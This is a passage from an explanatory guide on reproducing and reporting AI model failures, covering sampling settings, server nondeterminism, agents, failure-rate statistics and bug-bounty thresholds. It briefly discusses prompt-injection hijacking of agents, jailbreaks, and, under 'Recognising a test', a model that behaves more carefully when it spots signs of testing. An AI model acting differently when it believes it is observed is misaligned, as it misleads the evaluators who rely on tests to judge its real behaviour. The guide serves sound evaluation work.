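| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
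| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

If denying the request is wrong, the agent makes this mistake about once in 50 requests at temperature 1, but only about once in 1,300 at temperature 0.5. A developer testing at 0.5 could easily make several hundred attempts without seeing a failure that customers encounter every day.

Another setting, top-p, can remove the failure. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest before the random choice. At temperature 1, the probabilities of the first three actions add up to 98.1%. With top-p at 0.95, the software would discard the fourth, and the agent would never deny the request.

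Sampling also affects whether models refuse harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 1, the decision to refuse, partly comply or fully comply changed between seeds for 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0, it changed for 5% to 12%. Some of these changes arose because another language model labelled the replies inconsistently. Requests involving copyright were by far the least stable, probably because it is less clear whether a model should refuse them. Larger models may behave differently.

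In principle, a seed makes sampling repeatable, as it does for a flaky test, if the model, text, settings and arithmetic also stay the same. Companies that host models have promised less. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, a guide to a 2023 feature, told users that outputs with matching seeds and settings would "mostly be identical", and Microsoft's *reproducible output* page describes the seed as a best effort. A user on OpenAI's forum later complained, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that OpenAI had deprecated the setting in one programming interface and left it out of another. Google's *Content generation parameters* still includes a seed in an example request for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

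Reporters are also losing control of temperature. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error if a request sets temperature or top-p to a non-default value. With an error, the reporter at least knows that the setting had no effect. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that it silently ignores these settings for that model. Google's Gemini documentation also describes temperature and top-p as deprecated and ignored.

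Even when a service accepts a setting, it may not apply it as the reporter expects. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro produced identical sequences of actions in over 99% of runs with the temperature set to 0.7. The service applied the temperature properly only after top-p was also set below 1.

Reporters who use a programming interface should record which settings they sent and whether the interface accepted them. People who use a chat website usually can't see these settings, but they can still count how often the failure occurs.

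### Arithmetic

Temperature 0 should remove the randomness, because the software then always picks the token with the highest score. In practice, hosted models still give varying answers. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to the way servers group requests:

1. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of a calculation can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1.
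2. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. The programs that do the model's arithmetic split long sums into parts, and they may split them differently for different batch sizes. The numbers then add up in a different order, and the token scores change very slightly.
4. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a slight change can put the other one ahead. The model then computes all later tokens from different text.

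The same prompt can produce different answers because the result can depend on other people's requests to the server, which a single user has no way of knowing. If the server received exactly the same requests from everybody, it would give the same answers. People often attribute the variation to the parallel processors inside a graphics chip (GPU) finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that this explanation is incomplete by multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and getting exactly the same result each time.

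To measure the effect, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to arithmetic programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

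This remedy slows the server down. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the best version of the new programs. The open-source serving program SGLang has since added a deterministic mode based on the same idea, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one request that needed a repeatable answer cut the speed of the whole batch, including other users' requests, by 56%. That gives companies a good reason not to offer repeatable answers to every customer.

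The problem persists in more recent measurements. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked seven commercial models, each through two services, whether documents about blood glucose meters met regulatory requirements. Each of the 14 combinations received the same 70 prompts five times a day for two days. All 14 gave differing answers to at least one prompt, and 12 changed their verdict at least once, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied".

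Most of these models were probably sampling, because they rejected or ignored a temperature of 0. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted that setting and did no separate reasoning before answering, but it still changed its verdict on 4 of the 70 prompts within a single day when run through Anthropic's own interface.

Suzuki isolated the effect of batching by running an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a private server and sending it several requests at once. With ordinary arithmetic, the answers varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the verdict varied on 5. With arithmetic that didn't depend on the batch, the answers to each prompt were identical, but the run took 18% longer. Suzuki works for the company that built this system, and nobody outside the company has repeated the work yet.

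Rounding can also differ because servers often save the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this at temperature 0, with only one request on the server at a time. When the server saved nothing between requests, every token was the same on every run. The paper then compared reused calculations with fresh ones on a small model doing 80 multi-step tasks. The output differed in 37% of tasks, or 83% when the model was compressed to use less memory. A reporter's first attempt can therefore leave saved calculations on the server that change the result of the second.

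Results can also depend on the hardware. When Suzuki moved the system to a different model of GPU, 30 of 650 verdicts changed even though the prompts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number of GPUs can also change the output, and that the problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer.

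I doubt that rounding alone often has much effect on a failure rate measured over many runs, because it doesn't tend to favour wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, *Same Request, Different Answer* found that reusing calculations made some answers wrong and others right, with no detectable overall change in accuracy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding shifts the probabilities of tokens, so it may also affect results at temperatures above 0. Rounding matters most to a developer who wants to replay one exact conversation.

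A user of a hosted model can't see or control the batch, the saved calculations or the hardware, but they can record the time and the service they used to reach the model. People who run a model themselves can record the hardware and serving software, and can often turn on a deterministic mode.

### Changes the reporter can't see

The developer may also be testing a different system from the one the reporter used, most obviously a different version of the model.

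Some model names always refer to the same version, and others refer to whichever version is newest. Anthropic says that "claude-opus-5" is fixed. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the model behind "chat-latest" will change regularly, so a report that gives only this name doesn't identify a version. The server's response may not identify it either. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) recorded the model names requested from six services and the names returned. All 200 responses to requests for Mistral's "mistral-large-latest" repeated that name, with no version. For names like these, the date and time may be the best evidence of which model answered.

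Providers eventually remove fixed model versions. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company gave six months' notice in July 2026 that it would remove a group of older audio and transcription models. Once they're gone, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to reproduce a failure in them.

A company can also change the hardware, the serving software or the model itself without changing the model's name. Faults in serving software can make answers worse, as happened at Anthropic in 2025. Suzuki found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on each prompt in all five runs on any one day. From one day to the next, however, it changed its verdict on one or two of the 70 prompts, which testing on a single day would have missed.

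Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes. OpenAI's 2023 guide describes a "system fingerprint", a code in each response that changes when the company updates its infrastructure. Some interfaces also return token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these can reveal changes as small as one extra training step, but says that outsiders rarely monitor hosted models for changes.

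Default settings can change between versions. Claude Opus 4.8 answers without separate reasoning unless the request enables it, but Opus 5 reasons by default. A developer who reruns an old request with default settings on Opus 5 changes both the model and whether it reasons, so if the failure disappears, either change could be the reason.

The service that delivers the model may also affect how often its answers vary. Suzuki sent identical requests to the same version of Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's interface and through Amazon's. The full answer varied on 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's interface, but on only 2 through Amazon's. For the other six models, Suzuki found no difference between services in how often verdicts changed.

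A safety filter can also affect which model answers. According to Anthropic's guide, Opus 5 has filters for cybersecurity requests, and customers can have another model answer whatever the filters refuse. The person typing the request might never learn that a different model replied. Anthropic's API gives the category of a refusal, which a reporter could record.

Finally, the user's message is only part of the text that the model receives. The model behind the kettle shop's assistant also receives the shop's instructions, known as the system prompt, and perhaps search results or notes from earlier chats. If the shop adds "Never mention guarantees" to the system prompt the day after the employee's test, the developer may no longer see the failure. The employee opened 20 new chats to keep them separate, but an assistant with a memory feature may carry information from one chat to the next.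 If it saved a note about a "60-day guarantee" after one failure, the later failures weren't independent.

The employee can turn off any memory feature, or at least say whether it was on. The shop can supply the system prompt and the model name. A customer usually can't see either, so a customer's report can be accurate and still leave out something needed to reproduce the failure.

### Agents and changing surroundings

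An agent's runs have more chances to differ, because each action affects what the agent sees next. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each one. It will make at least one serious mistake in about 63% of runs, and the mistake will usually differ from run to run.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Given five attempts at each task, it would be expected to solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of tasks would have a mixture of successes and failures. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the agents' scores steadier between runs.

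One example concerned Django, a tool for building websites. The agent's first 93 tokens were identical in two runs at temperature 0. It then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

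Bjarnason and colleagues argue that small early differences like this one grow into different strategies. That is plausible, but early differences are too common to predict the outcome well, and an agent can often reach a correct answer in several ways. At temperature 1, two runs of one agent typically differed by the fifth token. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, an agent using Llama 3.1 70B answered 20 questions five times each. It averaged 3.3 different sequences of actions per question at temperature 0.7 and 2.3 at temperature 0, but its accuracy was 82% at both.

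An agent's runs may diverge at particular decisions. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, found the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications. It attributes this to the larger number of decisions in such tasks, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) studied an agent that searches a company's documents, and found that runs began to differ when the agent planned its searches. Some pairs of runs gave users conflicting information even after identical searches. A report about an agent should therefore include its actions as well as its final answer.

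The agent's surroundings can also change. A web page may have new text, a database may have new records, or an outside service may be slow to respond. Suppose the kettle shop's assistant looks up each order before it replies, and invents a policy only when the lookup fails. A developer who tries the same message while the lookup is working will see nothing wrong. Setting a seed doesn't help, because it has no effect on the database. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording each tool's response and replaying it, or testing against a frozen copy of the data.

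### Wording

A paraphrased prompt is a different input to the model and can have a different failure rate. In the refund example above, suppose a new wording raised the score for denying the request from −1 to 0 and left the other scores unchanged. At temperature 1, the chance of a denial would rise from 1.9% to 5.1%.

Bjarnason and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which edits that kept a prompt's meaning, such as changes to spacing, punctuation or capitalization, substantially affected models' performance. The size of the effect on a particular failure is hard to predict, so it has to be measured.

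Comparing wordings requires repeated runs of each one, because a difference between single runs may be due to sampling. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses this design. The researchers wrote 15 questions about the H5N1 bird flu virus and five variants of each, then sent every question and variant to each model 30 times. The repeated runs of the original questions show how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

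Wording matters much less in the steps of an ordinary bug report. Someone who reads "tap the Add button" or "press Add" will tap the same button, and the program will receive the same input. For the kettle failure, "ask for a refund on a kettle bought three weeks ago" is a reasonable summary, but a developer who follows it has to make up a message, while the employee's transcripts contain the exact words.

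The reporter can record and control the wording, so they should copy the prompt exactly, including any spelling mistakes. If they have time, they can also try a few paraphrases. A failure that occurs with several wordings probably affects more users than one that depends on a single odd sentence.

### Recognising a test

An attempt to reproduce a failure could also change the model's behaviour by making the conversation look like a test. Suppose a developer uses the customer name "Test User" and the order number 12345. If the model is more careful when a prompt contains signs of testing, the developer will measure a lower failure rate than real customers experience. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of wording because the signs are part of the prompt. The developer can use realistic details, or run realistic and obviously artificial versions many times each and compare the failure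 rates.

### What to record

| Cause | Software counterpart | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A test that uses an unrecorded random seed | Number of runs and failures; temperature, top-p and seed sent, and whether the interface accepted them |
| Rounding, batches and saved calculations | A bug that depends on what else the computer is doing | Time and service used; for a private server, its hardware, software and settings |
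| Model version | A different build of the program | Model name requested and returned, date, and system fingerprint if there is one |
| System prompt, memory and earlier messages | Settings, or data left over from earlier use | Full text the model received, if available; whether the chat was new and memory was on |
| Safety filters and switches between models | An outside service that handles some requests | Which model answered, and the category of any refusal |
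| An agent's actions and surroundings | Live data, or an outside service that sometimes fails | Every action and tool response, with times; a copy of the data if possible |
| Wording | A different input file | The exact prompt, and results for any paraphrases |
| Recognition of a test | A bug that disappears when a developer attaches a debugging tool | Whether names and data were real, realistic or obviously artificial |

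## How many runs does it take to show that a model failure is real?

One run is enough to show that a failure can happen, provided the reporter has a full transcript and the output is clearly wrong. Estimating how often it happens takes more runs. A developer who reads only "it reproduces" can't tell whether to expect the failure on every attempt or once in a hundred, so a report should give a failure rate and an uncertainty range. Five runs will almost certainly reveal a failure that occurs half the time, but revealing one that occurs in 2% of runs takes about 150.

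### How a failure can stay hidden

Suppose a prompt fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, two runs both succeed with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and so on:

chance of seeing no failures in n runs = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in 20 runs is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. To find how many runs give a 95% chance of at least one failure, set the chance of seeing none to 5% and solve for n:

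n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 2%, this gives 148.3, so a developer needs 149 runs.

| True failure rate | Chance that 20 runs show nothing | Runs for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost zero | 5 |
| 15% | 4% | 19 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Safety tests often run each prompt only one to three times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models with similar scores on such tests can fail at substantially different rates when researchers repeat the prompts many times. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, 100 runs of each prompt gave a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. If every prompt failed 5.5% of the time, three runs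 of one prompt would show no failure 84% of the time. But these rates are averages over many prompts, so a few prompts that nearly always fail could account for many of the failures.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Broadwater warns that runs on a hosted service may be correlated, for example because of a temporary condition on the server. Twenty runs within one minute could then provide less evidence than 20 independent runs, and spreading them over several days would help.

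### What a clean test rules out

A developer who sees no failures can use the same equation to work out how high the rate could still be. Set (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solve for p. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a failure never appears in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. After 20, it could be as high as about 15%, or 14% by the exact calculation. Developers should therefore record the number of attempts, so the next reader can work out how high the failure rate could still be.

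### A range for the failure rate

The employee saw the invented guarantee in 3 of 20 chats, or 15%. The true rate could be much higher or lower.

Until recently, people who tested language models rarely reported this kind of uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged them to do so and recommended the standard textbook interval. If p̂ is the share of runs that failed, the 95% interval is:

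p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

This method works well for thousands of results but badly for 20. For the kettle failure, it gives an interval of −1% to 31%, but a failure rate can't be negative. After 20 clean runs, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the failure never happens. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the method on simulated data with a known true rate. Even with 100 results, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

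They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is easy to calculate. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that is reasonably compatible with the observed share:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The right-hand side now depends on the possible true rate instead of the observed one, so it doesn't shrink to zero after a clean test. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

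[p̂ + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

If a model fails in 3 of 20 runs, the 95% interval for its failure rate is 5% to 36%. If many reporters calculated 95% intervals from their own runs, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Bayesian version, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely, gives almost the same interval.

A developer trying to reproduce the kettle failure should plan for the lower end of the estimated range. If the failure rate is 15%, 19 runs would probably be enough, but at 5% it would take 59. More runs by the employee would narrow the range. For example, 15 failures in 100 runs would narrow it to between 9% and 23%.

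Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because doing so changes the behaviour being measured, as it did in the refund-dispute example. A reporter should test at the setting users get.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also advises evaluators to run several trials of each test item and report intervals or standard errors. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, sets no minimum number of trials and tells evaluators to weigh precision against cost.

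### OpenAI's 50% rule

A company that receives failure reports has to decide how often a failure must occur before investigating it. On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that sets a threshold for attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks another person's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

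The announcement gives no such figure for the programme's other categories, although ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports a general requirement that issues be consistently reproducible. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The 50% rule wouldn't cover the kettle failure either, because no attacker is involved.

The announcement also doesn't specify how many runs a reporter needs. Six successful hijackings in ten attempts look like a pass, but the Wilson interval runs from 31% to 83%. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten, and one that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. Even 60 successes in 100 attempts would barely put the whole interval above 50%.

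The rule does save work. If an attack succeeds half the time, a triager who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work. If it succeeds 8% of the time, the triager needs 36 attempts for a similar chance, and each attempt may involve setting up accounts and web pages. The number of reports is also growing. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026.

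However, the rule excludes dangerous attacks that succeed less often. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, calculates that an attack that succeeds 8% of the time would cause 80,000 unauthorised money transfers a day if the agent made a million tool calls a day. That figure assumes that every call contains the attack. If only one call in 10,000 did, there would be about eight transfers a day, which is still enough to worry a company. An attacker can also keep trying. At 8%, nine attempts give a better-than-even chance of at least one success.

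The post suggests that reporters give a success rate over at least 20 attempts and the transcript of at least one full success. This seems a better rule, because triagers could then weigh the rate against the possible harm and the number of people exposed. Twenty attempts is a low minimum, though, because an attack that works 8% of the time has about a 19% chance of failing all 20, which would leave the reporter with nothing to submit.

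### Rare failures in widely used products

A failure that few testers would see can still affect many people. If a shop's AI assistant handled a million refund requests and invented a guarantee in 2% of them, it would make 20,000 false promises. A failure with a rate of one in a million has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million uses.

Real users send different prompts, each with its own failure rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and users send each one once:

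chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A few prompts often account for much of the risk, and a small test is unlikely to include them. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast how bad the worst prompts would be in a much larger set:

1. They estimated the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small test.
2. They converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
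3. They took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored at least as high.
4. They extended the line to rarer prompts, such as the worst one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It made forecasts possible even when no reply in the small test had shown the behaviour.

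Forecasts of misuse risk for 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean anything from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Across all the prompt-set sizes tested, the forecasting method underestimated the risk of the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

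In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities instead of counting bad replies. This takes much less compute but misses other ways of expressing the same information. They also ran a smaller experiment with real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 for each prompt. In 75% of cases in that experiment, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's rate of bad replies would exceed 50%.

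The method assumes that future prompts resemble the ones in the test. Attackers adapt, and a product may attract new kinds of users, so the true risk could be higher than estimated. Repeating an estimate won't necessarily expose its errors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tested two estimation methods on small models with one to four layers. Five repeated estimates for the same output usually agreed closely, and most of the error came from differences between outputs.

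A single reporter can rarely do this much testing, but a developer can do it and also check its usage records for similar failures. If the product has enough users, a report of one clear failure may therefore be worth investigating even when the failure rate is uncertain.

### Fresh runs after a search

Reporters usually find failures by trying many things, which makes the failures they report look more frequent than they are. Suppose a reporter tries 200 prompts once each, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 0.5%. There is a 63% chance that at least one will fail. Any prompt that does will have failed in its only run, so its apparent failure rate will be 100%.

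Repeating each prompt doesn't remove the problem. If the reporter runs each of the 200 prompts 20 times, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 5%, there is a 96% chance that at least one will fail four or more times. That prompt will seem to fail at least 20% of the time, although its true rate is the same as the others'.

After choosing a prompt, the reporter should run it again and count only the new runs. They should also say how many prompts they tried, because a failure found in one of 200 prompts may be less common in practice than one found on the first attempt.

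The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises people who adjust prompts and settings before a test to make the adjustments on one set of data and report results from another. It calls neglecting this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in such work. The guidance is about testing what models are capable of, but the same reasoning applies to failure reports.

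Stopping at the first failure also inflates the reported failure rate. If the true rate is 5% and many reporters each stop at the first failure, their reported rates will average about 16%. A reporter should choose the number of runs in advance and finish them all.

### Many runs of a few wordings

The kettle report gives the failure rate for one exact message. The shop probably cares more about how often the failure happens to customers, who each word their requests differently. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a summary of a report from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Performance on the wider population is harder to measure precisely because the test questions are only a sample of it.

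Suppose the employee writes 10 versions of the refund request and runs each 20 times. That makes 200 runs, but they carry less information than 200 runs of different wordings, because a wording that fails once is likely to fail again. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per wording, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same wording. The correlation is 0 when the wording makes no difference to the failure rate, and 1 when each wording either always fails or never does. With 20 runs per wording and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 200 runs therefore provide about as much information as 200 / 6.7 ≈ 30 independent runs.

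| Wordings × runs of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 20 | 6.7 | 30 |
| 20 × 10 | 3.7 | 54 |
| 50 × 4 | 1.9 | 105 |
| 200 × 1 | 1 | 200 |

Extra runs of the same 10 wordings would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would give only as much information as about 33 independent runs (10 ÷ 0.3).

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible, but real values vary widely. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran questions from GAIA, a test of AI assistants, 64 times each and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. Wordings of a single request probably differ less than separate questions do. In the paper's example with 400 runs in total, testing 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing 10 questions 40 times each. The paper also gives a simpler error formula that treats every run as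 independent, which Miller had already warned against.

Ignoring the correlation can make a result look far more certain than it is. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on sets of 100 maths problems made from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

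One common remedy is to resample whole groups. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, drew prompts at random from its results, keeping all the replies to each prompt together. It did this 1,000 times, recalculated the failure rate each time, and used the middle 95% of those rates as the interval. This method is less reliable with few groups. Qiu found that with 10 templates, intervals from a similar method contained the true score 85% of the time. Using a correlation estimated from separate data gave better results.

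For some tasks, repeating the same prompt adds little information. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of coding problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for the overall score by only about 14%.

In other tests, the overall rate stays steady while individual results change:

- In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one group, and 8 on a second attempt. It gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of them.
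- In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a test of whether models can fix software and prove that the fix is correct, overall success rates were stable to within about a point over four runs, but results for individual tasks were not.

You can therefore learn little about any one prompt from a total. If half of all prompts fail when run once each, half of them may always fail, or every prompt may fail half the time. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this point mathematically, showing that one run per task may estimate the average well but can't establish how precise that estimate is for a fixed set of tasks. A developer would want to know which is true, because a prompt that always fails is much easier to investigate.

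### Checking a fix

A few clean runs after a developer makes a change are weak evidence that the change worked. Suppose the assistant invents the guarantee in 3 of 20 chats before the change and in none of 20 afterwards. If the change did nothing, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts.

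Miller gives a formula for planning such comparisons. For repeated runs of one prompt, it simplifies to:

runs per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the change. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there isn't one. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size.

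To tell a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate, a developer needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300, runs of each version. In that many runs, the developer would expect only about 46 failures before the change and 23 after it.

| Before | After | Approximate runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.5% | 275 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 450 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

A large improvement is much easier to confirm than a small one. Confirming that a failure rate has halved takes more runs when the failure is rarer. To show that the new rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, by the rule of three.

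Running a test thousands of times may be cheap for short chats but is expensive for an agent that works for hours. When the test covers many prompts, developers can save runs by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. In one of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance by a third. It doesn't help with repeated runs of a single prompt, because no run of the old version corresponds to a particular run of the new one.

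Nobody is likely to read 4,600 replies, so the developer will probably use another model to grade them. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good replies, an assistant that never fails will appear to fail 1% of the time. A person should check a sample of the grader's decisions, including some replies it passed.

### Writing the evidence down

Most reporters won't run thousands of tests, and they don't need to. Twenty runs can be useful evidence if the report makes clear how the reporter chose and counted them. The organisers of the DEF CON flaw-finding event also wanted systematic evidence rather than one bad output. The employee's evidence paragraph could read:

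> On 12 November 2026, between 14:00 and 16:00 UTC, I sent this exact message to the assistant on our website in 20 new chats, with memory turned off: "Hi, I bought a kettle from you three weeks ago and I'd like a refund." We accept returns for 14 days, so the assistant should have declined. In 3 of the 20 chats (15%; 95% Wilson interval 5% to 36%), it granted the refund under a "60-day satisfaction guarantee" that we have never offered. In the other 17, it declined and cited the 14-day limit. I first noticed the problem while trying about 30 questions about returns, and I have not counted that chat. I chose the number of runs in advance and read every reply myself. I have not tested other wordings, so I don't know how often customers see this. The page does not show the model version. If the true rate is near 5%, you may need about 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. I have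 attached all 20 transcripts.

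## What counts as a failure when a model has no exact specification?

A model's output is a failure if it violates a statement of what the model should do. That statement may come from the developer, the business using the model or the law, and often it is vague or does not cover the case in question. The software developers surveyed by Zimmermann and colleagues put little weight on expected behaviour, but in a report about a model, the expected behaviour is often in dispute.

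The kettle report is an easy case because the shop has a written 14-day limit. Suppose instead that a customer says the kettle arrived broken. In many countries, buyers of faulty goods have legal rights that a shop's policy can't remove. An assistant that cites the limit and declines might follow its instructions and still mislead the customer. Sensible people could read that transcript and disagree about whether the assistant had failed.

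### Software bugs that were not bugs

Software developers have a milder version of this problem. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It’s Not a Bug, It’s a Feature*, reread 7,401 reports that developers had closed as FIXED on five Java projects, and classified each by the work it led to. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% did not lead to a fix for faulty code. About 9% led to improvements in something that already worked, 5% to documentation changes and 4% to new features. Most of the rest concerned tests, tidying up and other tasks.

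Herzig and colleagues suspect that users call anything that disappoints them a bug, and that developers, who know the difference, rarely correct the label after solving the problem. Many trackers also label new reports as bugs by default. These disagreements over labels were mostly harmless because the developers had agreed in every case that something needed changing. The sample excluded reports closed as INVALID, where users and developers disagreed outright.

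The 33.8% also depends on how the researchers separated bugs from improvements. They counted excessive memory use caused by an inefficient algorithm as needing an improvement, along with requests to make an existing feature match its documentation. Cattell and colleagues define an AI flaw as behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so under their definition the documentation requests would count as reports of flaws.

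A user of the web server Tomcat reported that the program ignored a setting. The documentation had misspelled the setting's name, so the developers corrected the documentation and left the program alone. AI developers can also resolve a report by changing the description of the model instead of the model.

### 200 reports against one model

The closest thing to a direct test of failure reporting for AI models took place over two days at DEF CON in August 2024. The organisers invited participants to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 495 participants filed 200 reports, and a panel that included members of OLMo's safety programme paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the panel's perspective.

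The organisers first had to write down what the model was supposed to do. They wrote a model card that combined benchmark scores with statements of intent, because scores alone don't show which uses the developer intends to support. OLMo was meant to support all common uses of a language model, and WildGuard, a second model that filters harmful requests and replies, was meant to prevent harmful uses. The organisers deliberately made these claims too ambitious, which gave participants plenty to disprove.

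The panel judged each report on three criteria:

- **Significance:** is the problem important?
- **Evidence:** do the data support the reporter's argument?
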